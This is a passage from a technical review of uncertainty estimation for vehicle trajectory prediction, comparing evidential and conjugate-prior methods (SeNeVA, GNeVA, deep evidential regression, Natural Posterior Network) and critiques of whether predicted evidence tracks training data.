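| Roundabout | 68% | 79% |
| Intersection | 36% | 3% |

Guessing would score 50%. On this estimate, SeNeVA's entropy gives a useful signal for merging and a weak one for roundabouts, but at intersections it tends to be lower for unfamiliar data than for familiar data. The ensemble does better than SeNeVA at roundabouts and much worse at merging and intersections. Lu, Cui and colleagues conclude that SeNeVA distinguishes unfamiliar data better, which is true for two of the three road types. With either method, a car that treated low entropy as a sign of familiarity would be misled at intersections.

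Total entropy is also the wrong quantity for this purpose because it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Lu, Cui and colleagues suggest that the result for intersections may reflect their more complex traffic, which includes cyclists and pedestrians. If the seen intersections were busier, their higher entropy could be aleatoric and unrelated to familiarity. Distelzweig and colleagues argue for separating the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different responses. A vehicle might, for example, ask a human to take over when epistemic uncertainty is high. An ensemble can separate them by measuring how much its members disagree, but SeNeVA has only one set of fitted network parameters, so it has no such disagreement to measure.

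Another drawback of SeNeVA's entropy formula is that one of its terms is the same in every scene. The formula adds the average entropies of the displacements and the latent variable to the entropy of the component label. It uses the fixed prior for the label, so that term is always $\log K$, whether a driver has one possible exit or six equally likely ones. The sum also covers the displacements, latent variable and label together, rather than the car's path alone, which may help explain why SeNeVA's values are so much higher than the ensemble's.

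SeNeVA took 51 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,590 for the ensemble. The number of networks alone would not normally explain this 31-fold difference. If the ensemble had the usual five members and ran them one after another, each would have taken about 318 milliseconds, more than six times as long as SeNeVA. The networks' design or the way the researchers ran them must account for part of the gap. SeNeVA's entropy requires random draws of the latent variable, so it lacks the sampling-free calculation that a conjugate prior allows.

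SeNeVA was more accurate than GNeVA on the INTERACTION validation set, with a minFDE of 0.43 metres compared with 0.64. The two predictors differ in too many ways for this to show that the Normal–Wishart prior reduced accuracy. In SeNeVA's tests, using a separate network to choose the components, much like GNeVA's proxy, cut minFDE from 0.51 to 0.43 metres. Good accuracy evidently does not require the conjugate prior, so any argument for using it must be based on better uncertainty estimates.

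### Related predictors and what their priors cover

In *PhysVarMix*, Li and Westerlund (2025) combine a mixture with rules that keep paths physically possible for a vehicle. They too call the mixture "variational Bayesian", but their network outputs the means, variances and weights as single values. The method also samples a latent variable, but the published formulas for the mixture's parameters do not use it. The only KL term in the loss pulls the weights towards a uniform distribution in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

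One term in this loss rewards larger variances, while another penalises the errors of paths drawn from the mixture, which tend to grow with the variances. The loss has no likelihood term, so the fitted width depends partly on the weight of 0.1 that Li and Westerlund gave to the reward. We therefore cannot treat that width as an estimate of how much drivers' paths vary.

Li and Westerlund tested PhysVarMix in simulations where the car acts on its own predictions, so its errors can build up. On recordings from the company Lyft, it collided in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 6.5% for the best rival. On nuPlan, a public benchmark for planning, it collided in 6.8%, compared with 9.3%. A separate experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from a simple change to the training data, which was to randomly shift the car's recorded position. The collision rate on the Lyft data was 3.8% with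 these shifts and 8.1% without them. Li and Westerlund did not test PhysVarMix specifically on unfamiliar roads, and the collision rates don't show whether its variances are reliable.

*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) presents the method most similar to GNeVA. It puts a Normal-inverse-gamma prior on the mean and variance of each coordinate at each time step, and a Dirichlet prior on the probabilities of the possible paths. The Dirichlet prior covers the mixture weights, which GNeVA leaves as single values. For six paths of thirty steps, the network outputs $6\times30\times2\times4=1{,}440$ numbers for the positions and six for the path probabilities in one pass.

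Because the coordinates are treated separately, each component's noise is independent in the two directions and cannot form an ellipse along a diagonal exit road. The network outputs $\eta$, $\beta$, $a$ and $b$ for each coordinate, and the Normal-inverse-gamma formulas then give the expected noise and the uncertainty about the mean. Marvi and colleagues add these two quantities, sum the results for both coordinates, and then average over the path. The final figure for a vehicle again combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although the separate parts remain available.

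GNeVA learns its prior, whereas Marvi and colleagues use a fixed one that represents almost no evidence, and a KL term pulls the network's outputs towards it. They also add the penalty

$$|y-\eta|\,(2\beta+a),$$

which makes a wrong forecast more costly when the network also claims strong evidence. For a 4-metre error, the penalty is 56 with $\beta=5$ and $a=4$, but only 10 with $\beta=0.5$ and $a=1.5$. The true position $y$ is known only for training scenes, so the network must extrapolate this caution to unfamiliar ones. Marvi and colleagues rely on it doing so when they use high predicted uncertainty to select under-represented scenes for further training.

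Other researchers use conjugate priors only to help fit the mixture. In *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction*, Raftari, Soorchaei and Fallah (2026) fit separate mixtures to cars' speeds and headings. They use Gibbs sampling with conjugate priors to find a starting point for expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for maximum-likelihood fitting. Each parameter of the finished components is a single fitted value. A neural network then selects among the components for each scene and corrects the resulting paths.

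Raftari and colleagues limit the width of each component by splitting any whose forecast variance exceeds a threshold, so each component's standard deviation is at most about 3 metres per second for speed and 15 degrees for heading. An unusual track cannot widen the components either, because they are Gaussian. The forecast can become more uncertain only by spreading its probability over more components. The limit keeps individual forecasts narrow, but it also prevents a component's width from indicating that the scene is unfamiliar.

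*Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) applies the Normal–Wishart prior to the narrower problem of how one driver follows the car ahead. Each component of the model describes a traffic scenario and has a Normal–Wishart prior on its mean and precision. The observation noise variance has a separate inverse-gamma prior for each driving style. The model uses an established car-following formula instead of a general neural predictor, so the approach does not extend directly to choosing between exits.

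These methods remain exceptions. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes mixtures of Gaussians as a de facto standard for motion forecasting but notes that researchers often, for simplicity, use a fixed covariance that is the same in every direction. With a fixed covariance, a component is as wide at a miniature roundabout as on a familiar road.

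## Whether predicted evidence reflects how much data the network has seen

In the exact Normal–Wishart updates, β and ν are counts that rise by one with every recorded car. In GNeVA, a neural network instead computes β and ν from the scene, using weights fitted to the training data. They were meant to improve on point estimates of the means and covariances, but they are themselves point estimates, one level up. They can indicate that a road is unfamiliar only if training makes them large where recordings are plentiful and small where recordings are scarce.

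### What training with the ELBO rewards

For a single component, the ELBO of one training case is the expected log-likelihood of its outcome minus the KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Suppose $n$ training cases have practically the same input, so the network must output the same posterior $q$ for all of them. Their average ELBO is

$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathcal N(y_i\mid\mu,\Lambda^{-1})\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\big\|\,p\big),$$

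where $p$ is the prior. This equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, with

$$q^*(\mu,\Lambda)\ \propto\ p(\mu,\Lambda)\,\exp\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathcal N(y_i\mid\mu,\Lambda^{-1})\Big\},$$

so the best output is $q^*$. Bayes' rule would put the *sum* of the log-likelihoods in the exponent, but here it is their average, which carries the weight of one observation. With a subscript 0 for the prior's parameters, $q^*$ is a Normal–Wishart distribution with

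$$\beta=\beta_0+1,\qquad \nu=\nu_0+1,\qquad \eta=\frac{\beta_0\eta_0+\bar y}{\beta_0+1},\qquad V^{-1}=V_0^{-1}+\frac Sn+\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_0+1}(\bar y-\eta_0)(\bar y-\eta_0)^{\top}.$$

The comparison below of the two rules uses $\beta_0=1$, as in the earlier roundabout exit example. The epistemic share of the forecast variance is again $1/(\beta+1)$.

| Recorded cars near this input | β from Bayes' rule | Epistemic share | β that training favours | Epistemic share |
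|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8.3% | 2 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | 2 | 33% |

The predicted evidence does not reflect the number of training cases because the loss includes the penalty once for every case, so the prior's influence grows in proportion to the amount of data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make this point about classifiers in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*.

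In a mixture, the likelihood term for component $k$ also has the responsibility $r_k$ as a factor, but the penalty does not. The terms of GNeVA's loss that contain $\beta_k$ average to

$$\frac D2\left[\frac{\beta_0+\bar r_k}{\beta_k}+\log\beta_k\right],$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the component's average responsibility at that input. The minimum is at $\beta_k=\beta_0+\bar r_k$, whatever the values of the other parameters. With $\beta_0=1$, an exit that 5% of drivers take gets a β of 1.05 and one that 95% take gets 1.95. The predicted evidence then measures how popular an exit is, which the mixture weight already states.

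Changing the weight of the penalty does not make the predicted evidence match the data count. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the optimal β for a single component becomes $\beta_0+1/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1/10{,}000$ for a training set of 10,000 cars gives a β of about 10,000 at every training input, including the only recording of a miniature roundabout. To get the right count, $\lambda$ would have to vary with the amount of data near each input, which is the quantity the network was supposed to estimate.

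The loss does not constrain β at inputs unlike any training case. A real network is less flexible than the derivation assumes, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. Its β may therefore still be lower on unfamiliar roads, but the loss gives no reason to expect this.

### Two parameter settings with one forecast

Many engineers train evidence with a different loss, which comes from Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*. Their network predicts a single number $y$, such as a distance, by outputting the four Normal-inverse-gamma parameters η, β, $a$ and $b$. The loss for one training case is

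$$-\log \mathrm{St}_{2a}\!\left(y\,\Big|\,\eta,\ \frac{b(1+\beta)}{\beta a}\right)+\lambda\,|y-\eta|\,(2\beta+a).$$

The first term rewards a Student-t forecast that makes the recorded outcome probable. The second term penalises confident errors, and Marvi and colleagues later adopted it. Amini and colleagues had considered a KL penalty towards a prior with no evidence, but that divergence is undefined. When they used a prior with very little evidence instead, the results were highly sensitive to the exact amount.

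Compared with dropout and ensembles on nine regression datasets, the method had the best average log-likelihood on seven and was within experimental error of the best on the other two. It took about a quarter to a third as much computing time. The log-likelihoods depend only on the Student-t forecast, so they cannot show whether the network divides its uncertainty correctly into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

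Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, explain why the likelihood cannot teach the network this division. A Student-t distribution has three parameters (degrees of freedom, centre and scale), whereas the network outputs four numbers. Different values of β and $b$ can therefore give the same forecast. With $a=2$:

| β | $b$ | Squared scale of the forecast | Expected noise | Epistemic variance |
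|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, and no number of recorded outcomes can distinguish one row from another. Along this path, $b=2\beta/(1+\beta)$ and the epistemic variance is $2/(1+\beta)$, so the same forecast is compatible with any epistemic share of the variance between 0 and 100%.

The penalty breaks the tie because it is smaller when β is smaller, not because it uses the data. As long as some error remains, the loss therefore keeps decreasing as β falls towards zero along the path. A fully trained network would attribute all its uncertainty to ignorance at every training input, even after 10,000 recordings.

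The way the penalty counts evidence is also questionable. A Normal-inverse-gamma distribution corresponds to β imagined observations of the mean and $2a$ of the variance. Meinert and colleagues credit *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) with pointing out that $\beta+2a$ would therefore be a better total than $2\beta+a$. Correcting the total would not remove the tie, because the penalty would still favour the smallest β.

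### Why it works on test problems anyway

Deep evidential regression nevertheless often produces high epistemic uncertainty where data is missing. Meinert and colleagues investigated this by repeating one of the original experiments. They drew 1,000 inputs $x$ between −4 and 4, set each outcome to $x^3$ plus noise with standard deviation 3, and trained 50 small networks from different random starting weights. As in the original paper, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the data.

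They traced this to how quickly the network learned each region, which largely determines the final value of β. The penalty lowers β at a rate proportional to the current error, so β falls fastest where the network fits badly. Errors are largest in the first rounds of training, so these rounds mostly determine how small β ends up.

A network usually takes longer to fit a region with few examples, but its speed of learning also depends on how complicated the pattern is and how noisy the outcomes are. In a second experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on one side of a narrow peak and 0.1 on the other. The network fitted the peak poorly, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and similar on both sides. Instead, the estimate included some of the noise, which made it uneven. Dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the forecast largely corrected this.

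The aleatoric estimate was more clearly wrong. In the first experiment, it peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, although the true noise was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t forecast, which the likelihood does determine, was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore suggest using that width as the aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt\beta$ as the epistemic uncertainty. They warn that only relative changes in the epistemic value are meaningful.

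Their test on photographs complicates this proposal. They retrained the original network to estimate depth from more than 27,000 indoor images and used outdoor driving scenes as unfamiliar inputs. The original epistemic estimate was almost identical to the width of the forecast, and $1/\sqrt\beta$ was less useful.

An ordinary network with a fitted Gaussian produced a similar effect. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps, and after 45,000 it was less well calibrated but separated indoor from outdoor images better. Since a fitted standard deviation can rise on unfamiliar inputs without an evidential prior, the prior may contribute little to the success on unfamiliar images.

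### What the theorems rule out

Could a better loss solve the problem? Bengs and colleagues consider networks that output a distribution over class probabilities, such as a Dirichlet over the probabilities of the exits a car may take. They simplify the task to repeated tosses of one coin and set two requirements. The expected uncertainty about the coin's bias must never rise with more tosses, and must fall at some point. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the output must converge to a point mass, with all its probability on the true bias.

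Their first theorem covers losses that average an ordinary convex loss over the output distribution, without any penalty. For a convex loss, predicting the average bias is at least as good as spreading probability around it, so the best output is a point mass whether the coin has been flipped twice or a million times. For a Gaussian, the same argument implies that β and ν are infinite at every training input.

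The other two theorems cover common losses, such as the logarithmic loss and the squared error, with an added penalty of weight λ for moving away from a uniform prior. If λ is too large, the output never converges to the true bias. Bengs and colleagues conclude that if λ is too small, the output is a point mass at every sample size. They acknowledge that there may be a gap between these two ranges of λ.

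The second requirement always fails because, under the paper's general formula, the best output with unlimited data is proportional to the prior times $\exp(-\text{expected loss}/\lambda)$, which remains spread out for every fixed positive λ. The output can collapse completely to a point only if $\lambda=0$. A tiny positive λ makes it extremely narrow, but its width does not depend on the number of tosses.

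The coin from earlier shows the size of the error. After 49 heads and 49 tails, Bayes' rule left a variance of about 0.0025. With the logarithmic loss and $\lambda=1$, training favours Beta(1.5, 1.5), whose variance is 0.0625, three quarters of the prior's. More tosses would not change this variance if heads and tails remained equally frequent.

Bengs and colleagues also ran simulations with the squared error. For a fair coin, the average entropy of the best output, in bits, was:

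| Weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

The maximum entropy, for a uniform distribution, is 9.97. The researchers read the table as support for the theorems because the amount of uncertainty depends heavily on an arbitrary $\lambda$. But entropy falls steadily along each row, which a penalty on every toss would not produce. With $\lambda=1$, it would keep the entropy at about 9.96 throughout.

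The published values instead match a penalty charged once for the whole dataset. The best output then has a variance of about $\lambda/(2N)$ after $N$ tosses, which gives 8.19 bits for $\lambda=1$ and $N=100$. The simulations therefore show a milder fault than the theorems do, because evidence grows with the data, but on a scale that $\lambda$ sets. This growth would be useful if it carried over to motion prediction, but a road network has no single count that suits every scene. A single count is enough in the simulations because all the tosses share one bias.

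All these results stem from missing information. A loss compares one output with one outcome, and neither includes the number of similar cases in the training set. A network can learn the frequency of an outcome from examples because the outcomes follow that frequency, but no recording contains a "correct" amount of ignorance from which to learn β.

Later work covers more of the methods in use. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, report that *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proves the same result as Bengs and colleagues, that the best output under standard evidential losses is a point mass. These proofs do not apply to a loss with a fixed penalty towards the prior. Under such a loss, the fault is that the network predicts a constant amount of evidence instead of an infinite amount.

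*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) extends the criticism to the priors that motion predictors use. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists two priors for regression, the Normal-inverse-gamma and the Normal–Wishart. The 2024 paper shows that two earlier methods, one with each prior, have equivalent training objectives and share the same flaw. It does not cover the loss of Amini and colleagues, for which Meinert and colleagues give a separate argument. It also does not deal specifically with mixtures, but the result $\beta_k=\beta_0+\bar r_k$ shows that a mixture has the same problem.

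### A Bayesian defence of predicted evidence

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, reply that evidential networks do follow a form of Bayesian inference. They start from a generalised version of Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power τ. With a Dirichlet prior, one observed label then adds τ to the count for its class instead of 1. They interpret a network's output as a count of this kind that varies with the input:

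$$\alpha_k(x)=W a_k+e_k(x),$$

where $a_k$ is the prior probability of class $k$, $W$ is the strength of the prior and $e_k(x)$ is the evidence that the network predicts. The usual losses, including the one with squared error, then follow from fitting the network's Dirichlet to the generalised posterior.

This interpretation explains where the losses come from and what their settings mean. For example, the weight of the KL penalty is $1/\tau$. But the interpretation does not make $e_k(x)$ a count of recordings, because the network is still fit to posteriors that each contain a single label. Training with $\tau=1$ therefore again rewards the prior plus one observation.

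Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the method uses a point estimate of the network's weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. They call the remaining uncertainty "distributional uncertainty" and show that for large totals $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the mutual information between outcome and class probabilities is about $(K-1)/(2S)$, or about 0.1 for three exits and a total of 10. They say this agrees with the critics' finding that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data.

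Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, try to supply the missing target instead. They use possibility theory, which scores each hypothesis from 0 to 1 by how compatible it is with the evidence. The scores don't have to add up to 1. A setting of the network's weights scores highly if it fits the training data well. A prediction for a new input gets the score of the best-fitting weights that would produce it. A second network learns to approximate these scores with a function of Dirichlet form.

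The method ties uncertainty about a prediction to uncertainty about the weights, which the standard evidential losses ignore. However, its closed-form training loss assumes that the network has very high capacity, and it covers classification rather than the prediction of positions. Ni and colleagues report that it matches or beats other networks that output distributions over predictions.

### Using evidence only to rank cases

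A more modest defence drops the claim that β is a count. Meinert and colleagues argue that a system that only hands uncertain cases to a human needs to rank cases well by uncertainty, but doesn't need accurate values. They also suggest that the speed of learning may carry information that the final minimum of the loss does not, because that speed depends on the training data.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis take this practical view in modelling clicks on search results. They prove that the likelihood of their model, too, is highest when its Beta distributions shrink to points. They still train it, adding techniques to stabilise the optimisation, and report that it captures epistemic uncertainty on items absent from the training data. The theorems describe the exact minimum of a loss, so a network whose training stopped short of that minimum could still order inputs usefully.

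However, that ordering needs to beat simpler methods. Hofman and colleagues compared two evidential methods with many others on ImageNet photographs. When each method could leave its most uncertain images unclassified, both evidential methods did consistently worse than an ordinary network. They were also among the worst at detecting images very different from the training set, while an ensemble clearly beat the ordinary network at this task. These are image classifiers, so the ranking of methods could be different for traffic, but the result counts against assuming that an evidential ordering is good enough.

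### A test on recorded traffic

Marvi and colleagues provide the closest test for motion prediction. They added their evidential outputs to the encoder of HiVT, a transformer-based predictor, and compared the result with four alternatives: the original HiVT, which fits a width to each position; a separate network that predicts HiVT's error; dropout; and an ensemble. Dropout and the ensemble each produced 30 paths, which they reduced to six by clustering and averaging.

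The table below shows results on Argoverse 2, a newer version of the Argoverse driving dataset. The researchers computed the rejection area by removing the most uncertain predictions step by step and measuring the remaining error, so a smaller area is better. The last column shows the rejection area divided by the average error.

| Method | minADE | minFDE | Rejection area | Area ÷ minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
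| HiVT with fitted widths | 1.06 m | 2.64 m | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Error prediction | 1.06 m | 2.64 m | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dropout | 1.06 m | 2.63 m | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble | 0.91 m | 2.15 m | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Evidential positions | 0.83 m | 1.78 m | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Evidential positions and path probabilities | 0.83 m | 1.80 m | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The evidential versions were the most accurate and had the smallest rejection area, but smaller errors reduce the area even if a method orders the scenes no better. On the ratio of area to error, the evidential versions did slightly worse than the others, and HiVT's fitted widths did best. On the older Argoverse 1, this ratio was between 0.38 and 0.40 for every method. The evidence outputs therefore did not improve the ordering, although the method as a whole improved the forecasts.

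Other benefits are clearer. A prediction took 5.6 milliseconds, almost nine times faster than with the sampling methods. With the Dirichlet outputs, the stated path probabilities also matched the observed frequencies much better. On Argoverse 1, the average gap was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the other methods. The tradeoff was a slightly larger error when paths are weighted by their probability, 2.98 metres instead of 2.87 on Argoverse 2.

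None of these tests used truly unfamiliar inputs. Marvi and colleagues trained and tested a separate model within each dataset, without holding out any city or type of road. They also show a map of the network's internal features in which sparsely populated regions have higher uncertainty. But the map covers validation scenes from the same dataset, and the uncertainty combines the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so it may be higher in those regions because unusual scenes are harder to predict.

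Their experiment on choosing training data better supports using predicted uncertainty to rank scenes. They trained a model on half of Argoverse 2, then added half of the remaining scenes, chosen in one of three ways. Random choice reduced minADE from 0.86 to 0.85 metres. Choosing the scenes with the highest predicted uncertainty reduced it to 0.81 metres, as did choosing those with the largest actual errors, which requires knowing the true paths.

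The model trained with uncertain scenes even did better than one trained on the full dataset, which had a minADE of 0.83. The comparison with random choice is fairer, because both models had the same amount of data. It shows that choosing scenes by their combined uncertainty finds useful ones, but not that the epistemic part is responsible, because the researchers never used that part alone.

### Calibrating the evidence itself

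Researchers are now looking for a direct test of reported epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary calibration requires that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a stricter condition for networks that output a distribution over an event's probability. Among all cases with the same reported distribution $\Psi$, the event's frequency must equal the mean of $\Psi$. Hoarau calls this epistemic calibration and gives an estimate of the calibration error that converges to the true value as data accumulates.

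Suppose a predictor gives a car a 70% chance of taking the first exit in two equally large groups of scenes. It reports a Beta(7, 3) distribution in one group and a Beta(70, 30) distribution in the other. If 55% of cars take the exit in the first group and 85% do in the second, the overall frequency is 70%, so the predictor passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one, which checks each group separately.

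The stricter test still does not check whether the evidence is right. Hoarau shows that it is equivalent to requiring

$$\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Psi}\big[(P-\phi)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}_{\phi\sim\Psi}[\phi],$$

where $P$ is the observed frequency in the group and $\phi$ is a probability drawn from $\Psi$. The left-hand side is the squared gap between $P$ and the mean of $\Psi$, plus the variance of $\Psi$. The variance cancels, and the condition only requires the mean to be right.

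If 70% of cars take the exit in both groups, the predictor passes, and it would still pass if the two Beta distributions were swapped. So would a network that gave no epistemic uncertainty, provided its probabilities were calibrated in the ordinary sense. Hoarau proves a related result, that in an epistemically calibrated model the spread adds no information about the outcome once the mean is known.

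Checking whether β follows the amount of data requires a different experiment. Engineers could remove most recordings of one kind of road, retrain the network, and see whether β falls for that kind of road and stays the same for others.

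## Posteriors that count real observations

Evidence follows the amount of data if we calculate it from the recordings instead of having a network output it. Several designs do this by splitting the predictor in two. A trained network turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and a small statistical model uses these features as its data. The plain Normal–Wishart updates needed a rule for how many recordings are relevant to the scene ahead. In these designs, a recording counts to the extent that its features resemble those of the new scene.

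### Counting the examples of each class

The image detector of Linderman and colleagues is the closest relative of the exact conjugate mixture. Their training images have class labels, so there is no sum over possible assignments, and each class gets its own exact posterior. For a new image with features $\phi$, the detector compares the known classes with an unseen one through

$$P(\text{class }k\mid\phi)\ \propto\ N_k\;p(\phi\mid\text{data}_k),\qquad P(\text{new class}\mid\phi)\ \propto\ \alpha\;p(\phi),$$

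where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$, $p(\phi\mid\text{data}_k)$ is that class's posterior predictive and $p(\phi)$ is the prior predictive. The constant $\alpha$ acts like a number of images set aside for unseen classes.

Suppose there is one feature and one class with 100 images. The class's forecast and the prior's forecast are both roughly Gaussian and centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively, and $\alpha=1$. An image with a feature value of 3 then has an 8% probability of belonging to a new class, and an image at 4 has a 73% probability. If the class had only 10 images and the same standard deviation, the probability at 3 would be 46%.

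The log-odds that an image belongs to a known class are

$$\log\sum_k N_k\,\frac{p(\phi\mid\text{data}_k)}{p(\phi)}\;-\;\log\alpha .$$

Changing $\alpha$ shifts every image's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the detector ranks images. But $\alpha$ does affect which images trigger an alarm, and an engineer has to choose its value without examples of the classes it represents.

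A popular detector that makes no mention of priors turns out to be nearly the same thing. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares an image's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole:

$$\max_k\Big[(\phi-\bar\phi)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}(\phi-\bar\phi)-(\phi-\bar\phi_k)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(\phi-\bar\phi_k)\Big].$$

Here $\bar\phi$ and $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ are the mean and covariance of all training features, $\bar\phi_k$ is the mean of class $k$, and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance within a class. Linderman and colleagues consider a conjugate mixture in which all classes share this covariance. They prove that its score approaches half the relative distance, up to a constant and a gap of at most $\log K$, when classes have many training examples and are far apart relative to their width.

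Uncertainty about the mean of a class with $N_k$ images adds about $1/N_k$ of the noise variance to the forecast's variance, which is less than 0.1% for a class of 1,300 images. With that much data, the Bayesian part of the calculation changes the forecast very little. It should matter more when classes are small or have different shapes.

### Letting the classes differ

Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that they differed more than chance variation between samples would produce. They therefore gave each class its own covariance, with a Normal-inverse-Wishart prior shared by all classes.

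They set the prior's centre to the mean of all features and its expected covariance to the average within-class covariance. An iterative algorithm then chooses $\beta$ and $\nu$ to maximise the marginal likelihood. Each round sets

$$\frac1\beta=\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[(\mu_k-\eta)^{\top}\Lambda_k(\mu_k-\eta)\big],$$

which gives a small $\beta$ when the class means are widely scattered compared with the noise. The fit for $\nu$ has no such formula and takes Newton-like steps. About ten rounds are usually enough.

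In two-dimensional simulations with ten classes of 20 points each, the flexible models clearly beat the shared-covariance model when class shapes varied widely. The results were less clear on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of ranking an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. Unfamiliar images are "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not.

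| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, rescaled | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.6 / 79.3 | 77.3 / 88.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
| Conjugate, shared covariance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Conjugate, full covariance per class | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
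| Conjugate, diagonal covariance per class | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Conjugate, coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

Full covariances did best on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 images, but worst by a wide margin on ImageNet. Each ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, while a covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. Linderman and colleagues also suspect the inverse-Wishart prior, because one number, $\nu$, sets the strength of belief about all those entries.

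Diagonal matrices avoid most of the problem by ignoring correlations. The coupled version adds one factor per class that scales all of that class's variances together, since a class with a large variance in one feature tends to have large variances in the others. This factor breaks conjugacy, but only in one dimension, so a numerical sum over a grid of its values is enough to compute the forecast. The coupled version gave the best score for near images on ImageNet.

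The size of that advantage depends on preprocessing. Linderman and colleagues rescaled and rotated the features before fitting, which helped the coupled model and hurt the softmax confidence. On the raw features, the softmax score for near images is 80.0 instead of 77.3, and the coupled model's is 79.5. The coupled model was also less accurate at the original classification task, at 76.5% compared with 80.4% for the shared covariance. For far images on ImageNet, and for CIFAR-100 generally, the results in the table don't justify the extra flexibility.

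Wiederer and colleagues had used a similar detector for traffic. They trained a motion predictor, froze its encoder, and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the encoder's features for each road user. A low density under the mixture marks the scene as unfamiliar. The detector can be added to an existing predictor without retraining it. They reported a 2.8% improvement over earlier detectors on the Shifts dataset.

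Traffic scenes have no obvious classes, so Wiederer and colleagues fitted their mixture by expectation–maximisation, with no prior. A conjugate version without labels would again need variational inference or sampling. An engineer could instead use labels such as "merging" or "roundabout", but would have to decide in advance which differences matter.

All these detectors model the inputs, not the positions where cars end up. They can flag a miniature roundabout as unfamiliar, but they don't widen the forecast.

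### Evidence from the density of features

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, connect the two. Their network outputs an ordinary fitted prediction, and a density model of the features determines how much weight that prediction gets against a fixed prior. For a one-dimensional outcome, let $\chi$ stand for a pair of averages, the mean of $y$ and the mean of $y^2$. The update is

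$$n_{\text{post}}=n_0+n(x),\qquad \chi_{\text{post}}=\frac{n_0\,\chi_0+n(x)\,\chi(x)}{n_0+n(x)},\qquad n(x)=C\,p\big(\phi(x)\big).$$

The prior has evidence $n_0$ and averages $\chi_0$, the network outputs $\chi(x)$, and $p$ is the density of the features. Charpentier and colleagues estimate $p$ with a normalizing flow, which transforms a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution through invertible steps. They call the constant $C$ a certainty budget. In the Normal-inverse-gamma distribution, $\beta=n_{\text{post}}$, $a=n_{\text{post}}/2$, $\eta$ is the posterior mean of $y$, and $b$ is $n_{\text{post}}/2$ times the variance implied by $\chi_{\text{post}}$.

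Suppose the network predicts that a car will travel 10 metres with a variance of 1, and the prior has $n_0=1$, a mean of 0 and a mean square of 100.

| Evidence $n(x)$ | Centre | Expected noise | Uncertainty about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9.99 m | 1.20 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 9.00 m | 24.9 | 2.49 |
| 0 | 0 m | no finite value | no finite value |

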